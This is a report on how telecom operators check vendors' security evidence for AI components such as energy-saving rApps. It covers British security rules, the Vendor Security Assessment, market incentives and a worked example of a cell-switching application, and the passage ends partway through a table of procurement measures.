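# Supplier assurance for AI components in telecom networks: checking vendors' security evidence before relying on it

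## What AI components do telecom operators buy, and what security evidence comes with them?

Supplier assurance is the work a buyer does to check whether a product is as secure as its seller claims. In telecommunications, the buyer is an operator, a company that runs a public telecom network, and the seller is a supplier, or vendor, of equipment, software or hosted services. A growing share of what operators buy contains a trained model, which is software whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted on data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An AI component consists of the model and the software and data pipeline it needs.

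Telecom operators use AI components to steer traffic, switch off parts of the radio network at night, look for faults and change settings. Most of what an operator knows about the security of these components comes from the vendor, but the operator is still responsible for the result. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026, "the UK Code") gives guidance to large and medium-sized operators. It leaves responsibility for a network's security with the operator, even when other companies do some of the work.

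### The parts of a mobile network

Phones connect to the network through base stations, which together form the radio network. *A Survey on Cloud-Based 6G Deployments* (Atalay, Famili and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern base station into a radio unit, usually next to the antenna, a distributed unit that does the time-critical scheduling, and a central unit that passes control messages and user data to the core. A cell is roughly the area that a base station serves with one antenna on one frequency, and a single mast often serves several cells. Low-frequency cells reach far and give basic coverage. Higher-frequency cells overlap them and add capacity for busy hours, so an operator can often switch a capacity cell off at night without anyone losing service.

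The core is the central part of the network, and in 5G it consists of programs. One registers each phone and tracks it from cell to cell. Others check the subscriber's identity, set up data sessions and forward traffic to the internet. Many of these programs now run on ordinary servers, sometimes ones owned by another company. For example, Atalay and colleagues report that Telefónica has partnered with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to host a 5G core entirely in the cloud.

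Phones, base stations, core programs and other operators' networks coordinate through signalling, the control messages that register a device, set up a call or move a session to the next cell. Engineers configure and monitor all this equipment through separate management systems. The UK Code describes the management plane, the part of a system that does the configuring and monitoring, as the most powerful part of the infrastructure and the primary target for anyone who wants to disrupt a network.

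Many AI components connect at that point. Networks that follow the specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body for open radio networks, have a standard control platform that can run applications from different companies. Applications called rApps work on timescales above one second, and those called xApps act within ten milliseconds to one second (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026, *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*). *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) notes that the radio units, controllers and rApps in one network may all come from different suppliers. It lists the buying and onboarding of outside applications and models among the gaps in current O-RAN guidance.

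### What the components do

Radio optimisation has the most visible deployments. Verizon plans to roll out Ericsson's rApp platform across the United States (IEEE ComSoc, *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*). One application on the platform reshapes the area an antenna covers. The two companies, which built the software, report that it raised download throughput in the field by 8.9% at best. AT&T also reports measurable gains (Tomás, 2026, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*). In September 2026, Ericsson had around 15 customers with AI in the radio network, including both live deployments and trials (Tomás, 2026, *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*).

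Energy saving is part of the same work and has a clearer business case. Rimedo Labs, a Polish company that sells software for switching cells off, estimates that the radio network uses over 70% of a mobile operator's energy. Rakuten Mobile in Japan cuts power at sites where nobody is using the network and restores it when a customer appears. Rakuten Today's *Rakuten Mobile reaches Level 4 autonomy for RAN energy efficiency* puts the saving at 20%. Unusually, Rakuten wrote that software itself. MasOrange in Spain followed the more common practice of deploying suppliers' software, using rApps from Ericsson and others for optimisation and energy efficiency, as Ericsson (2025) announced. Estimates of how widely operators have adopted these tools vary. AWS's telecom chief told Fierce Network, for *Telcos find AI's next big use case* (2026), that adoption in energy management and antenna steering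 was still "in its infancy".

3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, defines a place for AI in the 5G core called the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). The NWDAF collects data from other core functions and returns statistics or predictions, such as the expected load in part of the network or a warning that a device is behaving oddly. Other core functions can then act on this output, so a bad prediction may affect the network without an engineer reviewing it.

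Anomaly detectors flag cells or connections whose measurements depart from their usual pattern. Ericsson reports that in early 2026 Swisscom was close to putting three of them into its commercial network: one for cells, one for the uplink (the path from phone to base station) and one that proposes a root cause. Fraud detection applies similar methods to call and subscriber records, for instance to find banks of SIM cards that disguise international calls as local ones. When such a model only raises alarms, the dangerous error is a missed detection, so an attacker gains more by training it to ignore a pattern than by making it raise false alarms.

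Language models are the most recent AI components to arrive. Ericsson launched an "agentic" rApp service on AWS in February 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Ericsson launches Agentic rApp as a Service on AWS*. In this service, several AI programs plan and coordinate network optimisation, and the system converts engineers' typed requests from ordinary language into instructions. Most generative AI in telecoms is still used in customer service and office work, and only 16% of deployments concern network operations, according to Onyeagoro (2026) in *GSMA Launches Open Telco AI to Build Industry-Wide Foundation*. AT&T is well ahead of the industry here, with AI making about 700,000 changes a day in its network, according to an executive quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T and Comcast reveal huge AI impact on network operations*.

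Jiang and colleagues observe that regression, decision trees and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) are common in radio networks. Not all of these products use a language model, and methods for inspecting language models do not apply to the ones that don't.

### Four ways to deliver a model

The same energy-saving function can reach an operator in several forms, and the form largely settles how much of it the operator can inspect.

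Some AI models come built into network equipment. Vodafone UK uses Ericsson software that predicts quiet periods and puts 5G radios into near-hibernation, with energy savings of up to 70% in those hours, according to GSMA's *Ericsson - Vodafone UK, AI solutions for improved 5G energy efficiency*. With a built-in feature, the operator typically sees only an on-off setting, a few thresholds and the counters the radio reports. Because the model is one piece of a large software release, the operator may not be able to find it or notice when a new release replaces it.

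Operators have more direct access to AI that comes as a separate application. In 2025, AT&T put an independent supplier's rApp on its live network, running on Ericsson's platform, after testing that RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025) describes as rigorous. The operator receives such an application as a package, so it can store a copy, compute a fingerprint of the file, run the application in a laboratory and log its inputs and outputs through the platform's interfaces. The operator usually can't see the training data, and the supplier may encrypt the model file to protect its trade secrets.

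O2 Telefónica Germany chose a hosted service for its Nokia radio network. TelecomLead's *O2 Telefonica deploys Nokia's AVA for Energy SaaS solution* reports that Nokia's software analyses traffic patterns so that the operator can throttle back base stations in quiet periods. With a hosted service, the operator can see only the data it sends and the recommendations or commands that come back. The model stays with the supplier, often on a cloud company's computers, and the supplier could replace it at any time without delivering anything to the operator. Operators can see less of a hosted service than of any other form they buy, and the consultancy Analysys Mason (2026) reports high expectations that hosting will become the dominant commercial model for rApps because AI models need frequent updates.

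In the fourth form, the supplier builds on somebody else's model. Some developers publish their model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a supplier can download these, train the model further on telecom data and sell the result. For example, AdaptKey AI's Large Telco Model, which Onyeagoro lists among the models on the GSMA's new Open Telco AI portal, builds on NVIDIA's Nemotron. An operator that buys such a product can download and test the original model, which is a rare advantage. But the supplier's extra training changed the model, so good results for the original don't necessarily apply to the product, and the supplier itself may know little about the data used to train the original. This form can also be combined with the other three, and a hosted assistant may well run on an open-weight model that the supplier doesn't name in its sales material.

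### The documents that arrive with the product

A buyer's first information often comes from a catalogue page. Ericsson's *Rimedo Labs Cell ONOFF Switching rApp*, for example, lists the application as not AI-enabled and as "closed loop", meaning that its output changes the network without an engineer approving each step. Both details matter a great deal for risk, but neither shows how the developer writes or protects its code. Operators rely on six kinds of document for that information.

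The security declaration is the supplier's signed statement of how it builds and maintains secure products. Under the scheme in the UK Code's annex on suppliers, it covers matters such as how long the supplier will issue security fixes and whether the product contains undocumented administrator accounts. In a questionnaire, the operator writes the questions and the supplier's staff answer them. Operators also put their security demands into the contract. For example, Virgin Media O2 (2026) publishes its security schedule, which has chapters on information security, detection and legal compliance.

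A certificate records that an outside body found that a product or process met a named standard. The mobile industry has its own scheme for this, the GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which combines audits of suppliers' processes with product tests. A test report gives more detail, such as which version the testers examined, what they tried and what happened. The testers may be the supplier's own staff or a laboratory the supplier hired, and it is easy to miss which on a cover page.

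Component lists name the third-party software in a product, so the operator can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. Model documentation describes what the model is for, what data the developer trained it on, how accurate it was in the developer's tests and where it is known to fail. Of the six kinds of evidence, only model documentation exists because the product contains AI, and it tends to be the least structured.

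All six can be honest and careful work and still not show the operator that a supplier's claims are true, because a claim, the evidence for it and its validation are three separate things. Suppose a supplier claims that every outside software library in its application still receives security fixes. As evidence, it provides a component list with a version number for each library. The operator's engineers then scan the package they received and find an old library that the list leaves out, so the claim fails. The scan is validation because it checks the claim against evidence that the supplier did not select or control, which a longer list from the supplier would not do.

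### An application that switches cells off

The example from here on is an operator with 10,000 cells that buys an energy-saving rApp from an outside supplier. Every 15 minutes, the rApp decides for each cell whether to switch it off, which adds up to 96 rounds and 960,000 decisions a day.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles an rApp that Ericsson announced in 2023, which chooses power-saving features for each radio unit every 15 minutes across a whole network. The example's data flow follows the Open Networking Foundation's *Fyuz Webinar Slides* (2023). The platform gathers each cell's load, traffic and energy reports, the application decides which cells to switch off or on, and the platform passes the new configuration to the base stations. The example rApp has two parts. A trained model forecasts how busy each cell will be. Ordinary program code then compares the forecast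 with a threshold, checks that neighbouring cells can take over the remaining phones, and issues the instruction. A fault in either part can switch off a cell that people need, and Rimedo Labs warns in its own brochure that simply switching cells off risks dropped calls and coverage gaps.

Most of the 960,000 daily decisions will leave a cell unchanged, so the number is not directly comparable with AT&T's 700,000 daily changes. There are still too many decisions for an engineer to review one at a time, and even if 99.99% were right, 96 a day would be wrong.

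British guidance has two terms for software with this kind of reach. A Security Critical Function is any function whose operation is likely to have a material effect on the proper working of the whole network or a material part of it. A Network Oversight Function is a component that oversees and controls Security Critical Functions. Operators should normally treat every Network Oversight Function as security critical too, but many Security Critical Functions are not Network Oversight Functions because they control nothing else. Automation is likely to fall under both headings in the UK Code, which has separate rules for it. The example rApp can take down coverage across a region with one bad round of instructions, so it clearly meets the first definition. It also meets the second if any of the 10,000 cells it controls are security critical, which is a fair assumption with that many cells.

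The supplier sends all six documents and makes four claims that the operator would like to believe:

1. The model in the delivered package is the one that the testers examined. A test report names a product version, and a supplier can retrain a model without changing the program code around it.
2. The training data are trustworthy. They include traffic records from other operators' networks, which the buyer has never seen and which someone could have altered before training.
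3. The application never switches off a cell that people need for coverage. "Never" has to survive about 350 million decisions a year, including those on the night of a flood or a football final.
4. The supplier controls updates, so that no new model reaches the network without testing and the operator's approval. The supplier expects to retrain the model several times a year as traffic patterns shift, and each new version reopens the other three claims.

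## Why do operators accept suppliers' evidence without checking it?

An operator could test at least some of the energy-saving supplier's four claims before signing the contract. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often telecom operators do this, but the available indirect figures suggest that a lot of supplier evidence, though by no means all, goes unchecked.

### How common unchecked reliance is

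Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, probably has the best view of operators' habits. Its security report for October 2024 to October 2025 covers seven Tier 1 companies, with a relevant turnover above £1 billion, and 31 Tier 2 companies, with between £50 million and £1 billion. Some buy services from one another, such as virtual operators, which sell mobile service over another operator's network. Ofcom saw evidence that just under half of Tier 1 and 10% of Tier 2, or about three companies in each, may not be properly applying the UK Code's supply-chain measures when the supplier is another regulated operator. Some suppliers refused oversight. In other cases the buyer had "too much trust in the security of their supplier", most notably where virtual operators depended on a host network.

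Ofcom's other finding is more directly relevant to buying AI components. Over half of Tier 1 companies and a quarter of Tier 2, roughly a dozen in total, appeared to find meaningful security testing of new equipment uneconomic or impractical before awarding a contract. Most did some testing afterwards, and some are now building their own test facilities. Ofcom did not think either problem was serious enough for a formal investigation.

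The regulator drew these findings largely from the companies' written answers to its information requests, which are much the same kind of evidence an operator gets by sending a supplier a questionnaire. It plans to make more use of inspections and targeted tests.

*Telco sector faces rising risks in AI* (2025), from the consultancy EY, reports that 59% of telecom respondents say they have a robust method for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks, against 66% across all sectors. But only 59 of the 975 executives in the June 2025 survey worked in telecoms, so the 59% is about 35 people. The margin of error on the telecom figure is about 12 percentage points either way, so the seven-point gap could easily be chance. EY also found telecom companies less likely than others to use internal audits and outside attestations for AI, but its announcement gives no numbers.

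Neither the regulator nor EY measured how often operators validate suppliers' claims. A company can have a thorough method for managing AI risk and still accept the supplier's test report without checking it.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from outside telecoms. Whistic's *Tips to ensure the accuracy of your vendor risk data* reports that 61% of respondents validate suppliers' questionnaire answers with a third-party tool. Whistic sells vendor-assessment software and gives no date for the survey. Respondents whose tool only scans a supplier's public websites could presumably have answered yes, even though such a scan would reveal nothing about a trained model.

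The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* reports that in 2026, 64% of organisations across industries had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. About a third still had no process, and 24% assessed a tool only once. The figures don't show how many organisations test a tool and how many only read its documentation.

A survey of 154 risk professionals, which Help Net Security's *The current state of third-party risk management* covered in 2020, suggests that buyers often doubt suppliers' security claims. Although 81% said that at least three-quarters of their suppliers claimed to meet every security requirement, only 14% were highly confident that suppliers did. Ignorance of the problem is therefore a poor explanation for unchecked reliance, at least outside telecoms, and buyers' incentives and constraints deserve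 more attention.

### The supplier knows more than the buyer

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied the argument to security products in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001).

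Suppose half the suppliers of energy-saving applications work carefully, at a cost of £1.7m per product, and the other half carelessly, at £0.8m. A careful product is worth £2m to an operator and a careless one £1m. An operator that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, £1.5m. At that price the careful supplier loses money, so it either leaves the market or starts working carelessly too. Only careless products remain, and an operator will pay at most £1m for one. The operator would have paid £1.9m for a secure product, and the careful supplier would have sold it one at that price, but the supplier had no convincing way to prove that its product was secure.

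Declarations and certificates help buyers tell careful suppliers from careless ones only if careless suppliers find them harder to obtain. A questionnaire does little to separate them, because a careless supplier can tick the same boxes as a careful one. Once nearly every supplier claims perfect compliance, the claim no longer helps a buyer choose.

Telecoms has shown signs of this pattern. The *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (2019), by DCMS, the government department then responsible for telecoms, found that British operators were skilled at playing suppliers off against each other, particularly on price. The review warned that extreme price competition could threaten investment in security, which is hard for a buyer to observe. Its extreme case was Huawei, whose engineering practices may have been good for business but led to poor security. A centre set up to examine Huawei's products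 uncovered those flaws, but few suppliers have been examined in this way.

Even buyers of security products have trouble judging their suppliers. *The cybersecurity trust reality in 2026*, published by the security supplier Sophos, reports that 79% of respondents find it challenging to judge whether a new security supplier is trustworthy, and 62% have the same trouble with suppliers they already use.

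AI complicates Akerlof's argument because the seller may not know the quality either. In *Telecoms Cyber Security Insights from Mobile World Congress 2025*, Chris Proctor of the security consultancy NCC Group reports that a major vendor at the industry's main trade fair admitted to his team that it had built no way for its AI to verify itself or for other AIs to check it. This is a single anecdote, but it is easy to imagine a similar situation with the example rApp. Its supplier may sincerely believe that nobody tampered with the training data, even though it has never checked. Penalties for lying do not deter false claims that a supplier believes, and a supplier's good reputation is weaker evidence than usual when the supplier is guessing too.

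### Few alternatives and limited access

When a supplier refuses to provide evidence, a telecom operator's threat to go elsewhere is often weak. Ericsson and Nokia dominate the supply of mobile core equipment in Britain, according to Ofcom. DCMS explained in 2019 that early 5G radio equipment had to work with the 4G equipment already on the mast, so changing supplier could mean replacing both. The Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Council (2024), which advised the British government, also warned of lock-in, where commercial factors or the supplier's behaviour make it hard for an operator to leave.

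An operator that buys a separate rApp can replace it with a rival's without changing any radios, provided that the control platform supports both, but an operator whose energy-saving model came inside the base station software has no such choice. Operators therefore have the most bargaining power over the products that are already the easiest to inspect.

The operator also needs a contractual right to inspect the supplier's evidence. Britain's *Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022* require the operator to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks that its suppliers create. Ofcom points out that the same legal framework places no duties on suppliers, so an operator can inspect only what the supplier has agreed to show. Before signing, the operator can make access to test records a condition of the sale. Afterwards it has to ask for a favour or pay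 for an amendment, without the leverage of competing bids. This is one reason why testing only after the award is a poor substitute for testing before it. Even good security clauses can be hard to monitor and enforce, which DCMS listed among the causes of what it called a market failure.

With AI, suppliers also have legitimate reasons to refuse operators the access they need to check the evidence. Anyone who holds a copy of the model weights and the surrounding software can run the model without paying for it. The training data may also contain other operators' traffic records, which the supplier has promised to keep confidential. But a supplier hiding a flaw will give the same answer as one protecting a trade secret, so the operator can't tell which it is dealing with.

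### Too few people to do the checking

RiskRecon, one of the companies behind the 2020 survey, reports that a typical programme had about 50 suppliers for each full-time employee, which leaves four to five working days a year for each supplier. In the same survey, 57% of respondents said that staffing regularly limited their ability to keep up. In Ponemon Sullivan Report's more recent *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, 60% of respondents say that a single assessment can take from four months to more than a year, and on average 43% of suppliers' responses need follow-up or correction.

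Checking the example rApp properly would take specialists in radio planning, software analysis and the ways trained models fail. EY cites a 2024 survey of 48 telecom executives in which cybersecurity and AI were the two skills in greatest demand, and says that many such posts are especially hard to fill. In EY's own research, 55% of telecom security chiefs said their budgets were inadequate. A security team without a machine-learning specialist can read a supplier's model documentation, but has little means of judging whether the accuracy figures in it are reliable.

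Existing staff also spend much of their time producing evidence for other people. GSMA's *The Impact of Cybersecurity Regulation on Mobile Operators* (2025) draws on interviews with 14 operators, some of which said that compliance work occupied as much as half of their security operations teams. One Asia-Pacific operator said that audits and their follow-up took up 80% of the year. Regulators, business customers and partners often ask for the same information in different formats. GSMA is the industry's association and has an interest in lighter regulation, and 14 interviews is a small sample. Still, the complaint is plausible, and suppliers face the same problem when operators ask them for evidence. If five operators buy the same rApp and each examines the supplier's development process, the supplier answers the same questions five times and the fifth operator learns little that the first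 did not.

### Paperwork as personal protection

A certificate also helps protect the manager who relies on it from blame. If a manager approves the rApp because it has a certificate, and it later switches off the wrong cells, the manager can show that the company followed accepted practice. A manager who orders a separate test takes on more personal risk. The mistake is partly the manager's if the test misses the flaw, and if it finds something, the manager has to delay a project that colleagues want or accept the risk in writing. Anderson similarly observed in 2001 that managers buy products they know to be second-rate from well-known suppliers because this lowers their chance of being fired when something goes wrong.

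Regulation can strengthen the habit of accepting evidence unchecked. Some respondents to the consultation described in the UK government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) said that Ofcom's monitoring pushed companies towards a "checklist" approach. Respondents also asked what level of validation the government expected for data and software used in network automation. The government declined to define a level, so that operators could judge by their own risks. This is defensible, since the right level for a fault alarm is surely lower than for software that controls 10,000 cells. But without a set level, a manager who commissions an expensive test can't point to a rule that required it.

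ISACA's *Five key considerations for avoiding complacency in third party security management*, from a professional association of auditors and security staff, calls certifications a useful starting point that shows a supplier's intention and effort. But it notes that certified organisations have recently suffered breaches, and advises buyers not to let a certificate replace a thorough assessment of a high-risk supplier.

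### Who pays when a claim is false

Even an operator with the staff, the access and a manager willing to take responsibility may decide that a check isn't worth the money. Suppose that the supplier's claim about coverage is false with a probability of 5%, that a false claim would cause £20m of damage, and that a check costing £0.25m would expose it 60% of the time. If exposure prevents all the damage, the check is worth

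£20m × 0.05 × 0.6 = £0.6m,

which is more than twice its cost. But much of the damage from a network failure falls on other people, such as customers who can't make calls and shops that can't take card payments. If the operator bears only 30% of the loss, the check is worth £0.18m to the operator, and a company that looks only at its own accounts will skip it. Society loses a net benefit of £0.35m.

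The numbers are invented, but they show how the other causes feed into the same decision:

| Situation | Value of the check to the operator | Cost to the operator | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator bears the whole loss | £0.60m | £0.25m | Yes |
| Operator bears 30% of the loss | £0.18m | £0.25m | No |
| Operator bears the whole loss, but poor access and skills cut detection to 20% | £0.20m | £0.25m | No |
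| Operator bears the whole loss, but the claim is false with a probability of only 2% | £0.24m | £0.25m | No |
| Operator bears 30% of the loss, and five operators share one check | £0.18m | £0.05m | Yes |

DCMS similarly found that companies in the telecom market did not bear the full costs of security failures. It also found that customers cared more about price and quality than about security, so an operator had little to gain commercially from being safer than its rivals. The Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Council uses an example that shows how large the losses to others can be. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million computers and, by one estimate, cost the British economy around £2 billion.

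Operators dispute that their incentives are too weak. They told GSMA that commercial and reputational pressure already makes them invest in security, whatever the regulations require. Cyberattacks can be expensive for them, with publicly reported spending on customer compensation and related provisions ranging from $100m to $350m. But both figures come from large data breaches, in which customers had an obvious complaint and someone to claim against. A night of patchy coverage is less likely to lead to a settlement of that size, so the operator's share of the loss probably depends a good deal on the kind of failure.

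In the example, the check pays for itself once the operator bears about 42% of the loss. If operators bear most of the cost of failures, as GSMA's interviewees imply, it would be in many operators' own interest to check more. The operators that told Ofcom such tests were uneconomic must either bear too little of the loss to justify the tests or believe that the tests find too little for their price.

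The 5% is the least well supported number in the calculation, and real operators have little data to replace it with. Ofcom received only nine reports of cyber incidents in the year and is investigating whether that low number is accurate. Of the 616 reported failures without a malicious cause, companies attributed 28 to software errors, design errors or faulty software changes, but they gave no cause for another 154. An operator could honestly conclude from this record that suppliers' false claims seldom do harm. But the record contains only the problems that somebody noticed, and the use of purchased AI to switch off cells is too recent to have produced much of a record.

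### When it makes sense to rely on others

An operator can still have good reasons to rely on other people's checks. A specialist supplier may know far more about its model than any customer could learn in a few weeks, and a laboratory that runs the same tests every month will probably find more than an operator running them for the first time. The last row of the table shows the benefit of sharing evidence, because a check that no single operator would pay for becomes worth buying when five split the cost. An operator that refused on principle to use anyone else's work would waste scarce staff on problems that others have already solved.

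Whether such reliance is reasonable depends on a few facts that an operator can establish. Someone other than the supplier should have chosen what to examine, because otherwise the shared evidence only repeats the supplier's claim. That person also needs enough access and skill to have found a problem, and something to lose by missing one. The evidence has to concern the version that the operator will run and the property that it cares about. For instance, a certificate for careful software development is not evidence about a model's forecasts.

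An operator can sometimes rely on the supplier alone if the potential damage is small and reversible. Suppose it first tries the rApp on a few dozen capacity cells, with engineers ready to switch them back on, so that a false claim could cost at most £2m. The check is then worth £0.06m even if the operator bears the whole loss, so spending £0.25m on it would be a mistake. Extending the rApp to all 10,000 cells changes the calculation, so that is a natural time to reconsider a decision not to check.

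The Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Council warned that operators' individually sensible choices of supplier can add up to a national dependency. Relying on the same evidence can create a similar collective risk that no single operator sees. If every operator in a country accepts one laboratory's report, any flaw the laboratory missed enters every network, and customers can't escape it by changing provider.

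For the example rApp, these conditions give different answers for different claims. Five operators could sensibly share one examination of how the supplier builds its software and controls updates, because the answer is the same for all of them. They can't share the answer on coverage in the same way, because whether a cell is safe to switch off depends on each operator's masts, hills and customers. A model that behaved perfectly in another network may never have been used in a valley where only one high-frequency cell reaches the road.

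## What do telecom security rules require operators to check?

British law makes telecom operators responsible for risks that their suppliers create, and government guidance sets out in some detail which tests operators may count as evidence of a supplier's security. The guidance covers network equipment in general, and the passages most relevant to AI are about automation.

### How the British rules fit together

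The Communications Act 2003, as amended by the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, requires operators to identify, reduce and prepare for the risk of security compromises. The Act's definition of a compromise includes anything that impairs a network's availability, performance or functionality. If the example rApp wrongly switched off cells across a town, that would probably be a security compromise even if no attacker was involved.

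The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 make these duties more specific. Regulation 3 covers how an operator buys, configures, manages and tests equipment. Regulation 7 requires the operator to use its contracts to make each supplier identify, disclose and reduce security risks in the product. The operator also has to consider the supplier's own suppliers, so if the rApp's developer bought its forecasting model from another company, the operator has to consider that company too.

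The UK Code describes how the government would prefer operators to meet these requirements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued version 1.1 on 14 July 2026 to replace the December 2022 version. Its technical content is based on a draft by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject. The Code's measures apply to the Tier 1 and Tier 2 companies that Ofcom's report covered. Operators with a turnover below £50 million don't have to follow the measures, but the regulations still apply to them unless they are micro-entities, such as a firm with ten employees and a turnover of £600,000.

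The Code is guidance, and an operator can meet its legal duties in other ways. But if Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect that an operator isn't following the Code, the operator has to explain why. Ofcom and the courts must also take the Code into account wherever it is relevant. The Act allows fines for breaching the underlying duties of up to 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day while the breach continues. The NCSC gives operators technical advice but doesn't tell them whether they comply, so an operator can't ask it to confirm that it has checked an AI supplier well enough.

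In the measures, "shall" means that the government sees only one viable technical solution. "Should" marks the best solution in most cases, with known alternatives, and "may" leaves several options open. The rule on which outside tests count as evidence uses "shall", and the advice on how to assess a supplier uses "should".

### The four stages of a Vendor Security Assessment

That advice is the Vendor Security Assessment (VSA), a method for judging the companies that make network equipment. The NCSC's *Vendor security assessment* (2022) was originally a separate document that the NCSC did not expect to become part of the Code, but the government now includes it there as Annex B. For each topic, such as how a supplier fixes security flaws, the VSA describes good practice and suggests ways to look for it. The assessment has four stages.

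In the first stage, Assess, the operator reads the supplier's security declaration. The NCSC recommends that suppliers publish their declarations. A supplier that does so can't easily promise different things to different customers, and outside researchers can challenge what it has written. But the supplier chooses everything that goes into a declaration, so it is best treated as a list of promises to check.

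In the next stage, Check, the operator or a third party spot-checks the supplier's records for particular product releases. Someone independent of the supplier chooses the releases. The NCSC sees no need to announce the choice in advance, because the supplier should already have the details in its own systems. In a spot check on the rApp, the operator might pick last March's release and ask who reviewed a certain code change, what problems the automated tests found and how the developers fixed them. The operator sees the records the developers made at the time, which are much harder to tidy up than a description of the process.

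A simple calculation shows why it matters who chooses. Suppose the supplier has issued 40 releases and skipped its own security tests on eight of them. If the supplier picks three releases to show, it can pick three good ones. If the operator picks three at random, the chance of finding at least one of the eight is

1 − (32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38) ≈ 50%.

With ten releases, the chance rises to 92%.

In the Analyse stage, the operator runs lab tests on either everything the supplier delivers or a random selection, so that the supplier can't prepare a special unit for the laboratory. If another organisation does the testing, it should use the same version track, hardware, software, firmware and configuration as the operator. The NCSC suggests repeating some of the supplier's own tests to see whether the results match. The Code also advises operators to use different testing tools from the supplier's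 where they can, presumably because the same tools tend to miss the same faults. The tests should be automated where possible, which makes them easier to repeat for a product that changes as often as the rApp.

The last stage, Sustain, continues for as long as the operator deals with the supplier. The operator holds the supplier to its declaration, looks for the root causes of problems and keeps a record for future purchases. Security incidents don't automatically count against a supplier, since almost every large company has them, but a very simple flaw or poor maintenance may. The supplier can't select this evidence because it comes from the operator's own experience. But the record takes years to build up, and a start-up selling its first rApp doesn't have one.

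### Why practice counts for more than documents

The NCSC advises operators to base their assessment on what a supplier has done, and not to rely exclusively on its documents. A document describes how a company intends to work, but it can't show that developers followed the process for a particular release, especially if they were behind schedule and a customer was waiting.

Telecom suppliers often make separate versions of a product for particular regions or operators, so an auditor may have looked at a process that the supplier doesn't use for the version it sells in Britain. The NCSC therefore expects little useful evidence from audits that rely on suppliers' documents, unless someone can verify that the audit relates to the security of the equipment itself. It criticises the paper-based assessments in the GSMA's NESAS scheme for this reason.

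Operators can still use outside evidence if it concerns the same hardware and code base as their own product. They must also be able to revalidate all of it, and someone must already have revalidated a randomly selected part, so a laboratory's promise that its test can be repeated is not enough.

The NCSC says its method "will always be fallible" because it can only provide examples of a supplier's behaviour. The UK Code notes that suppliers cannot pass, fail or comply with the VSA, so a salesperson who describes an rApp as "VSA compliant" is claiming a status that doesn't exist.

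Annex C of the Code has a more direct warning against accepting suppliers' evidence unchecked, in extracts from the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of indicators for judging how well an organisation manages its security. An organisation is normally rated "not achieved" on assurance if it takes vendors' claims at face value or assumes that its security works because it knows of no problems so far. Measure M5.01 tells operators to have regard to this part of the framework, and its deadline passed in March 2024 for Tier 1 operators and March 2025 for Tier 2. "Have regard to" is a fairly weak duty, but an operator that never checks its suppliers' claims would find it hard to argue that it has followed the Code.

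### When a third party's test counts as evidence

Measure M8.03 is the UK Code's strictest rule on evidence. An operator may accept a third party's security test of network equipment only if the test is repeatable, the testers worked independently of the supplier, and the results clearly apply to the operator's own deployment, including the hardware, software and configuration that the supplier is delivering. The rule covers rApps because the Code counts software as equipment.

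Suppose the supplier of the energy-saving rApp sends the operator a laboratory's test report. In May, the laboratory ran version 4.2 of the rApp on a simulated network of 500 cells, using traffic records from the supplier, which also paid for the work. The rApp never switched off a cell that people needed for coverage. The operator is about to receive version 4.3, which has the same program code but a retrained model. It plans to run this version on 10,000 cells, with a threshold that makes the rApp switch cells off more readily.

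Another team can repeat the test only if the laboratory kept, and is allowed to share, the traffic records, the simulator's settings and its definition of a cell that people need. If the records belong to another operator and are confidential, the buyer can't repeat the test on its own. M8.03 doesn't specify who must be able to repeat a test, so a rerun by the same laboratory, with the buyer's engineers watching, might be enough. But Annex B requires that the customer be able to revalidate the evidence, which suggests a stricter reading.

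The laboratory's independence is also doubtful. Under Annex B, the operator must satisfy itself that a third party was sufficiently independent and competent, and knew enough about the supplier's day-to-day practices. M8.03 has no rule about who pays, and suppliers commonly pay for tests of their own products. The bigger problem is that the supplier provided the traffic records and could have left out the nights when its model did badly. The laboratory could solve this problem by choosing the data itself.

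The report most clearly fails on applicability. The laboratory tested a different model from the one the supplier will deliver, with a different threshold, on a network one-twentieth the size of the operator's. Under M8.03, the operator can't count the report as evidence about version 4.3 on its own network. It can still use the laboratory's scenarios in its own tests or, before signing the contract, ask the laboratory to test version 4.3 with the operator's settings and data.

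M8.03 restricts tests by third parties but doesn't mention tests by the supplier's own staff. M8.01 and M8.02 require the operator to ensure that testing has taken place before it awards a contract, but don't specify who must do it. Read literally, they would let an operator rely on the supplier's in-house results, which are less independent than the laboratory report that M8.03 excludes. Given the rest of the VSA, this is very unlikely to be the intention, but an operator short of money and staff might well read the measures that way.

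### The other procurement measures

The table lists the Code's main measures on buying equipment and their deadlines. In the last four rows, a "new contract" is one signed after 31 March 2024 by a Tier 1 company or after 31 March 2025 by a Tier 2 company.

| Measure | What the operator has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| M4.02 | Use the VSA, as a recommended minimum, to assess suppliers before awarding a contract, and consider the total cost of ownership | 31 March 2024 (Tier 1), 31 March 2025 (Tier 2) |
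| M8.01 | Ensure before the award that someone has tested the security functions of all equipment | 31 March 2025 |
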